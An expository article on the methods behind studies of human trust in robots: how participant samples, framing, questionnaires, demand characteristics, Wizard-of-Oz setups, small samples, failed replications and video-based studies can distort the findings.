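# How participant samples, framing, self-report and novelty bias human studies of robot trust and alignment

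## What studies of robot trust measure and how they can mislead

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the research field that studies how people and robots affect each other. Much of its evidence comes from putting people in front of a robot, or a video of one, and trying to find out whether they trust it, would use it and feel that it serves them well. Four features of these studies can distort the conclusions: who takes part and how many, what the researchers tell participants about the robot, a reliance on questionnaires, and how new the robot is to them.

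In a hypothetical study of a common type, a university laboratory recruits 30 students. A research assistant tells them that the robot they will meet is "advanced". Each student then spends 15 minutes with the robot, a humanoid that chats and recommends answers in a short quiz. Afterwards the students rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. The average is 5.6, and the researchers conclude that people trust the robot.

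In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, Hoffman and Zhao (2020) build their advice around an even weaker example. A roboticist shows five students in a cafeteria a video of a robot walking beside a person and asks whether they would trust it to be safe. Four say yes. Hoffman and Zhao object that the answers may not measure actual trust. The students may want to please the roboticist, five may be too few, and nobody can tell whether 80% is high or low. The earlier example, with 30 students and a humanoid, is only somewhat stronger.

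The four distortions enter the study at different points. Recruiting students produces a young, educated sample, and at many universities the students also come from the societies that psychologists label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), as most research participants do. The word "advanced" is framing, which is what participants hear or come to believe about a robot's nature or abilities, apart from what it does. The rating is self-report, meaning data that people give about their own attitudes or behaviour. Since few of the students have talked to a humanoid before, part of the 5.6 may be a novelty effect, a change in response that occurs because the robot is new to the person and fades with exposure.

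### Trust, reliance, acceptance and alignment

Researchers usually separate attitude from behaviour by following Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, process controllers and other automatic systems. Earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and for the resulting state of risk. To separate these meanings, Lee and See used a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude. In the case of robots, trust is a person's attitude that a robot will help achieve their goals in a situation where it could fail them. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a robot's advice or leaving a task to it.

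Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A researcher who calls reliance itself "trust" counts all of these influences as trust.

What people say about a robot can differ greatly from how they use it. Suppose a night nurse thinks her hospital's delivery robot sets the wrong priorities but follows its list anyway because the hospital logs every deviation. She relies on the robot completely despite trusting it little, so a usage log would mislead researchers about her opinion. Now imagine a retired teacher who is fond of his companion robot and rates it 6 out of 7, but after six weeks leaves it in a cupboard because charging it is a nuisance. His stated acceptance (willingness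 to use the robot) is high but his observed acceptance (continued use) is nil, so a questionnaire would mislead researchers about his future use.

Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored as more trusting of automation caught more of its failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure complacency, the general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, on a monitoring task rather than a robot, but it gives a reason not to infer carelessness from a high trust score.

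Reliance can also be good or bad, depending on when it happens. Over-reliance means relying on a robot when it is wrong or unfit and the person could have done better. Suppose the humanoid in the quiz recommends ten answers and seven are right. A student who accepts all ten may over-rely up to three times, but to know how often, the researchers would need the answers she would have given alone. Appropriate reliance means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. A student who accepts only the seven right answers does this, but she might circle the same number on the trust scale as the student who accepts all ten.

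Alignment needs a similar split, between perceived and measured alignment. Perceived alignment is a person's judgement that a robot acts on their goals or values. Measured alignment is how well the robot's behaviour scores on the person's own goals, computed independently of their rating of the robot. Suppose a woman has told her kitchen robot to keep salt under a limit. She says that it understands what she wants, but nine of the last twenty dinners in its log were over the limit. Her perceived alignment is high, but the measured alignment is poor. Perceived alignment still matters for trust. Lee and See say that people base trust in automation on information about its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers made it). Purpose corresponds to benevolence between people, the sense that another's motives match one's own. After 15 minutes the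 students have seen little of the humanoid's performance and nothing of its process, so a friendly manner and the word "advanced" can have a large influence on their trust.

### Calibration

Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do, so high trust is not a good result in itself. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's ability, and it may lead people to misuse the system. Distrust is trust that falls short of that ability, and it may lead people to leave a useful system idle. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a failed navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

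The invented study cannot show whether the students' trust was well calibrated, because the researchers did not measure how often the humanoid was right. The students may trust it too little if it answers correctly 95% of the time, or too much if it does so only 60% of the time. Even with an accuracy figure, the researchers could not compare it directly with the trust score, because 5.6 out of 7 on a trust scale does not mean that students expect the robot to be right 80% of the time.

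Lee and See's notion of resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in ability, offers a way round this. Measuring it requires at least two levels of ability, so half the students could meet a humanoid that errs often and half one that seldom errs. If the ratings come out at 5.5 and 5.6, the students are hardly responding to the robot's competence, whatever a 5.5 means. Lee and See also describe specificity, which is whether people trust particular functions, or the system at particular moments, rather than the whole system all the time. A student might reasonably trust the humanoid on capital cities and doubt it on arithmetic, a difference that one overall rating would hide.

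### Random error, bias and two kinds of validity

Suppose the students' ratings have a standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, of 1.2 points. Another 30 students from the same university would give a slightly different average, and such averages typically vary by about 1.2/√30, or 0.22 points. This random error shrinks to about 0.07 points with 300 students, but a larger sample doesn't reduce systematic bias. If the word "advanced" adds half a point to everyone's rating, it still raises the average by half a point with 300 students, and the smaller random error makes that average look more precise.

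Internal validity is whether the manipulation caused the difference, and external validity is whether the result holds for other people, robots and times. The invented study has no manipulation, so it has no difference to explain. Hoffman and Zhao suggest that a hypothesis should end in a clause beginning "compared to", and adding one would fix much of what is wrong with the study. The researchers could toss a coin for each student and call the robot "advanced" to one group and "a prototype" to the other. This would spread the gadget lovers across both groups, and the researchers could then attribute a difference too large for random error to the wording.

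Sample size affects random error and statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The make-up of the sample mainly affects external validity. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because even a clean comparison among students may not hold for other people. Lee and See cite work by Riley (1996) in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They also cite a questionnaire answered by 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, in which the Americans were more trusting of other people in general, and conclude that findings on trust in automation may need checking when applied to another culture. Riek, Gunes and colleagues, writing on reproducibility in HRI, point to differences between young and older adults, and to how much people's liking for a robot varies with its design.

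Framing can bias both the level of trust a study measures and the comparisons it makes. When every student hears the robot called "advanced", the word biases their trust, and the 5.6 rating may not carry over to buyers who hear something else. When the assistant introduces a new version of the robot with more enthusiasm than the old one, the study loses internal validity because the effect of the introduction can't be separated from the effect of the new version. Novelty also causes both problems. It limits how well trust at a first meeting predicts trust in the sixth month, and it distorts a comparison between a new humanoid and a tablet that the students have used for years. Lee and See mention a finding that, in trust between people, a person's general readiness to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on, so a rating at minute 15 may reflect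 the student more than the robot.

Self-report doesn't fit well into either category. Hoffman and Zhao distinguish a construct, such as trust in the robot, from its operationalisation, the particular questionnaire or behaviour used to measure it. Even if the coin-toss study had no flaws in how it tested cause, it would establish only that the words changed the ratings, not whether they changed what students do with a wrong answer.

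### Demand characteristics

People also respond to being in a study. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term demand characteristics for the cues from which participants infer what the researcher expects of them. He included campus rumours, the recruitment, the experimenter, the laboratory and the procedure itself. He argued that participants mostly want the study to succeed, so they work out its purpose and act to support it, largely without being aware of doing so.

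When Martin Orne asked acquaintances for a favour and then for five push-ups, they tended to ask "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment tended to answer the same request with "Where?" In another trial, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. These were informal pilots with three or four people per group, so they illustrate compliance but don't measure how common it is.

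Participants' beliefs about what an experiment expects of them can affect their behaviour as much as their questionnaire answers. A student who accepts an odd recommendation from a humanoid robot may be doing what they think the experimenter wants, rather than following the robot. Observing choices instead of collecting ratings therefore does not remove the problem.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied explicit cues of this kind. On average, the cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21. This measure is closely related to the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. In the invented study, a shift of that size would be about a quarter of a point. The effect expected in a new study ranged from −0.46 to 0.89,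 so cues could also shift responses away from the hypothesis. Orne had foreseen this, noting that participants who see too plainly what the researcher wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, however, reports that explicit demand cues made no detectable difference across 2,254 participants. But those participants were online, away from the experimenter, whereas a student in a robotics laboratory may be sitting beside the person who built the robot. Unless a study includes its own check for demand effects, it is safer to treat the bias as probably modest and of uncertain direction. An obvious check is to ask students afterwards what they thought the study was about, but this can miss participants who guessed the hypothesis. Orne noted that participants and experimenters both prefer the participant to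 seem naive, because otherwise the data may have to be discarded.

### The Wizard of Oz method

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. Bejarano, Elbeleidy and colleagues (2024) count the method among the most widely used in human-robot interaction research. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a street study, used two of these operators. One drove the robot to a spot where it appeared to get stuck, then set it moving again once passers-by had helped. The other listened over a video call and chose the robot's on-screen replies from a set of prepared phrases.

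In Wizard-of-Oz studies, a hidden person controls the robot, which lets researchers study reactions to abilities that nobody has built yet. Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati pointed out in *The Oz of Wizard* (2009) that this kind of evaluation captures human behaviour but not actual robot behaviour. If a doctoral student next door types the humanoid's replies, a score of 5.6 measures the student participants' trust in a robot that converses as well as a person. Researchers can't use that score to judge whether trust is calibrated to the abilities of the product that eventually ships.

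*Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) argues that HRI researchers have largely dropped the second half of the Wizard-of-Oz method. Originally, a human "wizard" stood in for the hardest parts of a system under development. Developers then used the data to replace the wizard with code piece by piece, checking each time that performance held up.

### The main study designs

| Design | What researchers can observe |
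|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | What people say and do with a robot under controlled conditions, usually once |
| Online or video study | What many people think of a robot that they have not met |
| Framing experiment | What a description changes when the robot's behaviour stays the same |
| Questionnaire survey | Attitudes and stated acceptance |
| Goal-based evaluation | Whether the robot's actions serve goals that the person set out beforehand |
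| Wrong-guidance experiment | Whether people follow a robot when it errs |
| Field study | Who approaches a robot in an ordinary place, and what they do with it |
| Repeated sessions or long deployment | What remains of the response once the robot is familiar |
| Review or replication | Whether a result turns up again in other studies |

Tighter experimental control can make a study of robots less realistic. Steinfeld and colleagues describe a study of how close a robot should stand to a customer, run in a bare area of three metres by three, without other shoppers or noise. They prefer to test a real robot in its intended setting, but acknowledge that this takes far more resources and a working robot. Fischer, in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao, objects that strict experimental standards make field studies next to impossible and draw attention away from how context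 and culture change people's interpretation of a robot. The mentors in *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* (2022) advise doing both, with some studies run under strict conditions and others under varied ones.

*Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* describes a wine-recommending robot tested outside the laboratory, in a small supermarket. The people who used the robot were often not the wine buyers it was meant for, and groups engaged with it more than individuals did. The behavioural data also suggested a very different evaluation of the robot than the completed surveys did, and the researchers suspected a novelty effect.

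## Reviews and replications of published studies

Reviewers have gone through hundreds of published papers and recorded who took part and how many, because a single study can't show whether its sample of 30 students is typical of the field. A few teams have also repeated earlier experiments to see whether they get the same results.

### Who takes part

The ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, the field's leading venue, published at least 749 papers between 2006 and 2022 that together report 827 studies with human participants. Only 259 of these studies have a reported location. They took place in 272 locations, of which 203 (74.6%) are in Western countries, including 112 in the United States. Japan and South Korea account for 51 of the 69 non-Western locations. Only six studies took place in a country that is not high-income.

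Even fewer papers give nationalities, with only 68 of the 827 studies including a count. Of the 9,977 participants in those studies, 6,363 (64%) were American, 1,138 were Japanese and 171 were Indian. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and Indians more than a sixth. A few big studies may account for much of the American share. The 68 studies average 147 participants each, several times the usual number in this field, and a handful of large online samples from the United States would be enough to produce an American majority. The figure for locations is more reliable because it draws on more studies, but it also leaves out more than two thirds of the 827.

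*A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robert, Alahmad and colleagues, 2020) covered 84 studies published by the end of 2017. Fifty-seven gave their participants' nationality, and the whole set drew on just 12 countries. These included Mexico, Israel and Singapore, but not China, India or any country in Africa or South America.

Participants in the conference studies also seem highly educated. Of the 270 studies that clearly reported education, 239 had participants with a tertiary education and 21 included people with little education. Ages are more mixed than the stereotype of student samples suggests. Of the 391 conference studies that report a mean age, 134 have a mean of 24 or below, and the average age of participants in the studies Robert and colleagues reviewed was about 32.

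Familiarity with technology probably matters more for trust than a degree does. Fifty of the conference studies included engineering or computer science students, researchers or other technical people, whereas 15 had participants without that background. Thirty-five included roboticists, and only six deliberately excluded them. Someone who has programmed a robot knows roughly how speech recognition fails, and may dismiss an error that would alarm a first-time buyer. Twelve studies left out the intended users altogether, testing technology for disabled people on participants whom the papers describe as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing.

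People who volunteer for a robot study are presumably more curious about robots than those who don't. Robert and colleagues cite findings that extraverts trusted robots more than introverts did and were more likely to talk to them, and that people who scored high on openness to experience were more willing to accept assistive robots. If extraverted and open people volunteer more often, a study will overstate average trust even when its sample matches the population in age and nationality. Without data on the people who did not volunteer, we can only guess how large this bias is.

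### When a skewed sample matters

How much a skewed sample distorts a result depends on how differently the groups in it respond. Suppose students rate their trust in a robot at 5.6 out of 7 on average and older adults rate theirs at 4.0. A sample that is 90% students would average 5.44, but a population that is 30% students and 70% older adults would average 4.48. The error of 0.96 points is the difference in the share of students (0.9 − 0.3) multiplied by the difference in ratings (5.6 − 4.0). It is zero only if the sample has the same share of students as the population or both groups give the same average rating.

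However, many experiments compare two versions of a robot, and the average rating matters less in these. Suppose that having the robot explain its recommendations raises trust by 0.6 points in students and older adults alike. The skewed sample then gives the correct difference, 0.6, even though the ratings of both versions are almost a point too high.

An unrepresentative sample gives a biased estimate when the effect differs between groups. If students make up 90% of the sample but 30% of the population, and explanations raise trust by 0.6 points among students but do nothing for older adults, the sample shows an effect of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), three times the real population effect of 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6). If explanations instead annoy older adults and lower their trust by 0.4 points, the sample still shows a gain of 0.50, but trust in the population falls by 0.10.

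The counts of Western or student participants therefore can't show whether a particular finding is wrong. They are a good reason to doubt any claim of the form "people trust this robot", but a weaker reason to doubt a comparison. Doubting a comparison requires a plausible reason why different groups would respond differently, such as a feature that relies on small print on a screen, or a style of politeness that is normal in one country and odd in another.

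Testing for such a difference requires a large sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as in the earlier humanoid example, an effect of 0.6 points is a d of 0.5, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 128 people. Detecting that the effect is 0.6 points larger in students than in older adults takes about four times as many, some 500 people, half of them older. Researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample, which doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Statistical weighting cannot make up for a small sample either. If 90% of 30 participants are students, the weighted result relies on three older adults to represent everyone else.

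Few researchers have tried to replicate robot experiments across countries. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of whether results in human-robot interaction are likely to replicate, describes one attempt. Strait and colleagues (2020) had three research teams, in Germany, the United States and Mexico, run the same experiment on the joint Simon effect. In the original Simon task, a person presses a left or right key depending on, say, the colour of a signal, and responds faster when the signal appears on the same side as the key, although its position is irrelevant. The effect persists when two people sit side by side and each handles one key, as though each were also keeping track of the other's key. Strait and colleagues replaced the human partner with a robot.

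The joint Simon effect replicated. The teams had also planned to test a hypothesis about how participants perceived the robot, but two of the sites lost the data. That is a pity, because opinions of a robot seem far more likely to vary with culture than a delay of a few milliseconds in pressing a key is. With samples of 47, 51 and 72, the teams could have detected only large differences between countries anyway.

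### How many take part

*Crisis Ahead?* also brings together nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It gives a median sample size for four of them, and the table compares these with the figure from Robert and colleagues' review.

| Topic | Studies | Median sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncanny valley (unease at robots that look almost human) | 49 | 21 |
| Design of robots used at work | 81 | 22 |
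| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 29 |
| Personality (Robert and colleagues) | 84 | 36 |
| How close people and robots come to each other | 27 | 37 |

A few large studies raise the average sample size above what is typical. In Robert and colleagues' review, the mean is 60 participants, but the most common sample size is 32. In a meta-analysis of cognitive training with robots, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants.

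Small samples would be less of a worry if researchers had calculated beforehand that they were large enough. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) looked for these calculations, called power analyses, in the proceedings of two conferences. Of the 68 papers that reported an experiment on people with at least two conditions, five reported a power analysis. All five came from the 2020 edition of the conference described above. None of the 34 experimental papers at RO-MAN 2019, another large robotics conference, reported one. Some teams may have done a power analysis without reporting it, so the count may understate how many did.

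Two of the five papers calculated statistical power only after the experiment. If they used the effect they had just observed, the power figure adds no information, because it follows directly from the significance test. The other three papers covered five studies, and four of these recruited more people than their power calculations required. Judging by the sample sizes, three of those four are the joint Simon experiments in Germany, the United States and Mexico.

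### How small samples exaggerate effects

Statistical power depends on the number of participants, the size of the true effect and the threshold for significance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no true effect. Following the statistician Jacob Cohen, they usually aim for a power of 80%, which means accepting a 20% risk of missing a true effect.

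Suppose a friendlier voice raises trust in a robot by d = 0.3, and a team tests this with 15 people per group. For two groups of n people, the t statistic equals the observed d times √(n/2), and here √(n/2) is 2.74. With 30 people in all, t must exceed 2.05 to be significant, so the observed d must exceed 2.05/2.74, or about 0.75. The observed d varies from sample to sample around the true 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. It exceeds 0.75 in roughly one study out of eight, so the power is about 13%.

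Seven out of eight teams will miss the effect, and the eighth will report a d of at least 0.75, which is at least 2.5 times the true effect, even though it did nothing wrong. Two or three in every hundred significant results will have the wrong sign, suggesting that the friendlier voice lowers trust. A team would need about 176 people per group to reach 80% power for an effect of this size.

The invented numbers are close to those in real studies. A sample of 37, the largest median in the table, makes two groups of 18 or 19, and a study of that size has 80% power only if the true difference is close to one standard deviation. *Crisis Ahead?* concludes from the meta-analyses that most effects in the field are small to moderate. It also cites a summary of a century of social psychology in which the average effect was a correlation of 0.21, or a d of about 0.43. A study would need about 86 people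 per group to detect an effect of that size with the same power.

Some small studies have more power than they seem, because every participant meets both versions of the robot. If 30 people rate both voices, and their two ratings correlate at 0.5, the power to detect a d of 0.3 rises from about 13% to a little over a third. This is still low, and the design can also bias the ratings. The order of the two meetings can affect them, and a participant who hears two voices in a row can easily guess what the researcher is comparing, which strengthens the demand characteristics that Orne described.

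Exaggeration in single studies would do less harm if the seven unsuccessful teams also published. But journals and conferences prefer significant results, so a reader may see only the eighth team's study, and a meta-analysis that averages published studies will exaggerate the effect too. In one of the nine meta-analyses, Esterwood and colleagues plotted the effects they had collected against the precision of each study. Without selective publication, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. *Crisis Ahead?* reports a hint of bias in their plot.

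Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. The chance of a false positive in any one test stays at 5%, but false positives make up a larger share of the significant results. If researchers test 1,000 ideas and half are right, at 80% power they get 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so about 6% of their significant results are false. At 13% power they get about 63 true positives and the same 25 false ones, so nearly 29% are false.

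The share of false positives rises further when researchers run many tests and report the ones that work. A questionnaire that measures trust, liking, safety, intelligence and comfort gives researchers five chances to find a significant difference. If the robot's new voice has no effect and the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In their meta-analysis on personal space, Leichtmann and Nitsch found studies that tested many predictors, and it was sometimes unclear whether the researchers had reported every result. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers post their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis in a public archive before they collect data. Readers can then see which measures the team chose in advance.

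*Crisis Ahead?* also relays a proposal for a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.5% instead of 5%. This would reduce false positives, but it would make the exaggeration of effects worse unless samples also grew. With 15 people per group, an observed d would have to reach about 1.1 to be significant, nearly four times the true effect of 0.3.

Bartlett and colleagues accept small studies but want their results reported cautiously. In their example, researchers comparing a robot tutor with a human one need 64 learners per group for an expected d of 0.5 but recruit only 30, which gives a power of just under 48%. They find a significant advantage for the robot. Bartlett and colleagues would have them write that the robot may lead to better learning, that the true effect may be smaller than the observed one, and that larger studies should follow. This seems right, because with 30 per group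 only a d above about 0.52 is significant, so even if the true effect is exactly 0.5, every significant result overstates it.

They also defend small studies of people who are hard to recruit, such as the very old. For the cost of finding 30 people over 80 and bringing them to a laboratory, a team building a care robot could probably test several times as many students. That would increase statistical power but leave out the people the robot is for. If there is reason to think that the two groups respond differently, a small study of the intended users, reported with a wide margin of error, may be more useful than a precise study of students. Very large samples can also mislead. With 1,000 people per group, which is feasible online, a d of 0.09 is statistically significant, though hardly anybody would notice such a difference in use.

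### What happened when researchers repeated studies

A direct replication follows the original method as closely as possible, and a conceptual replication tests the same idea in another way, for example with another robot. If a direct replication fails, the most likely explanations are that the original result was a fluke or that one of the two studies was too small. A conceptual replication can also fail because changing the robot or setting affected the result.

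In the most thorough replication attempt that *Crisis Ahead?* describes, Ullman, Aladia and Malle (2021) retested one of their own findings on trust in robots, which they had come to doubt. The original study had 42 participants. They ran a conceptual replication with a different robot and 140 people, a direct replication with the original robot and 200 people, and an online comparison with 396 people. All three failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

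The sample sizes make that conclusion convincing. If the original study compared two equal groups, only a d above about 0.62 could have been significant. If the true effect were that large, a study with 100 people in each group would detect it about 99 times out of 100. An effect of 0.2 could still exist, but it would be much smaller than the one the original study reported.

The other failed replications are harder to interpret. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) retested a finding from research on computers about social desirability, people's tendency to give answers that will please whoever is asking. They replaced the computer with a humanoid robot, expecting its stronger social presence to help. They found no significant effect with 107 participants, a sample size based on a power analysis. If the participants were split into two equal groups, the study had 80% power to detect a d of about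 0.55, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Wijnen and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment using a virtual-reality version of the original robot and also failed to reproduce the original results. It is unclear whether this was because of the small sample of 38 participants or because a simulated robot affects people differently from a physical one.

Three projects failed to reproduce the original findings, and the joint Simon experiments partly succeeded. These are too few to estimate a success rate, and the selection was not neutral, since Ullman and colleagues picked a study because they distrusted it. Psychology has a better estimate from the Open Science Collaboration (2015), which repeated 100 published effects and counted 39 as replicated. *Crisis Ahead?* argues that robot research should expect similar trouble because it shares psychology's methods, preference for novel results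 and small samples. The argument is indirect but reasonable, since social psychology did worse than cognitive psychology in the 2015 project, and much research on robots is about social responses.

A failed replication doesn't always discredit the original study. If a true effect is d = 0.3, a replication with 15 people per group will miss it seven times out of eight. Two studies of this size will disagree about as often as chance alone would predict, so the sensible response is to run a larger one. But defenders of a failed finding can nearly always name some difference in the participants, the room or the robot that might explain the failure. *Crisis Ahead?* attributes this to a lack of theory. If researchers have not said beforehand under which conditions an effect should occur, no result can count against it. In the meta-analyses, effects vary widely between studies, which could mean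 that people and settings really differ, or merely that many teams measured trust with unvalidated scales.

Robot studies are also hard to replicate for practical reasons. Many robots are prototypes that only one laboratory owns, and both Ullman's and Strait's teams mention high costs and the difficulty of running another group's code. Strait's team responded by sharing its hardware requirements, a description of the physical set-up and the analysis code. In many early studies, participants had never met a robot before and knew robots mainly from films. As robots become ordinary, an exact repeat of such a study may give a different result even if the original was sound.

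Language models make studies even harder to repeat exactly. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 papers, published between 2021 and mid-2025, on robots that use these models. Only eight used a Wizard of Oz set-up, compared with 24 of the 84 older studies that Robert and colleagues had examined. The two sets cover different topics, so the comparison is rough, but a decline makes sense because a language model can now hold the conversation that once required a hidden person. One team used GPT-3 in this way to keep a human operator's expectations from influencing the robot's behaviour.

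Unlike a scripted robot, a robot with a language model does not say the same thing to every participant. It might happen to give three bad answers in one group of 20 people and none in the other group. Many of these robots also depend on commercial speech and language services, which the supplier can change or withdraw, so a later team may be unable to obtain the system used in the original study. If researchers published the exact model version, prompts and full transcripts, other teams could at least check whether the two groups had received equally good answers.

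### Does replicability crowd out field studies?

Fischer objects to Hoffman and Zhao that strict experimental standards make field studies next to impossible, and this objection is strongest when one considers how long experiments take. A laboratory experiment with enough power to detect a d of 0.3 needs about 352 participants, which at 45 minutes each takes 264 hours, or more than six working weeks with one robot. A team could spend the same weeks with the robot in a shop, where it might learn something it had not thought to ask about. A laboratory study that booked people one at a time would never have shown how groups took to the wine-recommending robot. Fischer's concern about context is more fundamental than the time required. If the meaning of a robot's behaviour changes with place and culture, a result that replicates every time in the same bare room may be reliable but of little use.

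The better reform proposals accept methods other than laboratory experiments. *Crisis Ahead?* recommends field studies, long-term studies and qualitative work alongside preregistration and larger samples, and it treats the laboratory as an unusual social setting. It draws on Scheel and colleagues' argument that behavioural scientists often test hypotheses too early, before they have observed and described what they want to explain. On this view, a field study that records who approaches a robot and what they do is a proper stage of research and needs no significance test. Bartlett and colleagues likewise exempt descriptive and exploratory studies from power analysis.

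A field study needs an adequate sample once it makes a comparison. For example, a team might put a talkative robot in a shop one week and a quiet one the next, then report that shoppers preferred the talkative one. This comparison is subject to the same random error as a laboratory study, so 20 shoppers per week isn't enough. The result could also reflect differences in weather, staff or special offers between the two weeks.

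Demands for rigour probably did not cause the shortage of field studies either. Robert and colleagues classed all 84 studies in their review as laboratory experiments, although 44 of them imitated a real setting such as a home or an office. Those studies date from 2005 to 2017, and judging by the 68 papers that Bartlett and colleagues checked, hardly anyone insisted on power analyses even two or three years later. Of the 86 papers in the newer set that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 58 include a laboratory experiment and 17 include a field deployment. Field studies seem to have been rare all along, probably because they are slow and costly and put more wear on the robot.

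Fischer's warning is better read as one about the future. If reviewers start to demand 352 participants from every paper, teams with one robot and a small budget will choose whatever design reaches that number fastest, and this will seldom be a field study. If laboratories shared the work, as the joint Simon teams did, each would need to recruit fewer people. Because the sites differ, the combined study would also give some indication of whether the effect depends on the place. Researchers could also repeat field observations at other sites, for example by putting the wine robot in a supermarket in another country to test whether groups are drawn to it there too.

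## Online and video studies

The fastest way to reach 352 participants is to replace the live robot with a video or written scenario and pay members of an online panel to answer questions about it. For *VID2REAL HRI* (2024), Hauser, Chan and colleagues recruited 420 people through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants. Each person spent about ten minutes watching four short videos of a four-legged robot that needed help with a door and rating what they saw. After removing 35 people for incomplete answers or cheating, the researchers had 385 left, more than ten times the largest median sample in the earlier table.

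### What a larger sample corrects

A sample of 385 leaves little random error in an average rating. Video also removes some noise that is unavoidable in a live study, because every viewer sees the robot do exactly the same thing.

The make-up of the panel is a separate problem. The 385 viewers were aged 19 to 75 and split almost evenly between women and men, so they were more varied than a class of students. But all of them lived in the United States, spoke fluent English, had no difficulty seeing or hearing, and had an approval rate of at least 95% on Prolific. The robot asks for help aloud in two of the four videos, and recruiting more viewers by the same criteria would not show how pedestrians who are hard of hearing respond to it.

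Viewers also have nothing at stake, and recruiting more of them doesn't change this. A robot in a video can't bump into them or make them late. When they say they would trust it, they are predicting their own behavior, and they lose nothing if they are wrong.

Some viewers may be mistaken about what they are watching. In the experiment in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), which used 12 videos, viewers were asked whether a person was remotely controlling the robot, whether it could do the task only in a laboratory or also in the real world, and which of three tasks it was capable of. An online study of trust would benefit from similar questions, because a viewer who suspects a hidden operator is rating something different from a viewer who thinks the robot acts alone.

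### The same robot live and on video

In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (2006), Woods, Walters and colleagues tested how much it matters whether people meet a robot in person or watch it on video. Each of 15 participants sat in an armchair while a robot brought them a television remote control, approaching from the front, the left and the right. They also watched a video of the same approaches with an actor in the chair, and about half saw the video first.

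Agreement between the two versions ranged from just under 60% on the preferred direction to 87% on whether the robot's speed was right. These figures are hard to interpret alone because some answers match by chance. If nearly everyone dislikes the frontal approach, most people will give the same answer twice even if their two answers are unrelated. The last column of the table shows how much agreement chance alone would produce, calculated from the individual answers that Woods and colleagues report.

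| Question | Same answer live and on video | Expected if the answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction | 57% (8 of 14) | 44% |
| Least preferred direction | 85% (11 of 13) | 74% |
| Robot's speed | 87% (13 of 15) | 47% |

Only the judgements of speed agree between the live and video trials much more often than unrelated answers would. Yet the group totals for preferred direction are identical in both, with seven people preferring the right, six the left and one the front. Six of the 14 changed their preference, but the changes cancelled out. A designer could have learned the most popular approach from the video, but not a particular person's preference. With so few people, the exact match is partly luck, and some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the video. Woods and colleagues think that many participants had no strong preference between left and right. If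 so, they might also have switched between two live trials.

When 42 people later went through similar trials in a rented flat, their comfort ratings when sitting at a table or standing against a wall again did not differ significantly between live and video trials. On video, the people at the table rated the robot as more efficient when it approached from the front than from behind, but they showed no such preference in the live trials.

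Physical presence seems to matter more when a robot asks people to do something than when researchers ask for their opinions. In one study, people readily greeted a humanoid and cooperated with it on simple tasks with books, whether it was in the room or on a live video feed. But when it asked them to throw books away, an unusual request, they were more likely to comply if it was physically present. They also gave the present robot more personal space. Since the video was live, a lack of interaction probably doesn't explain the difference.

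A 2015 review of 33 experimental works, *The benefit of being physically present*, also found that robots were more persuasive and viewed more positively when they were in the same place as the participants. But the review recorded the direction of each effect, not its size, and many of its comparisons used animated characters instead of a video of the same robot. That could matter because Kidd and Breazeal, in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, found that people responded differently to a robot and an animated character, but similarly to a robot in the room and one elsewhere.

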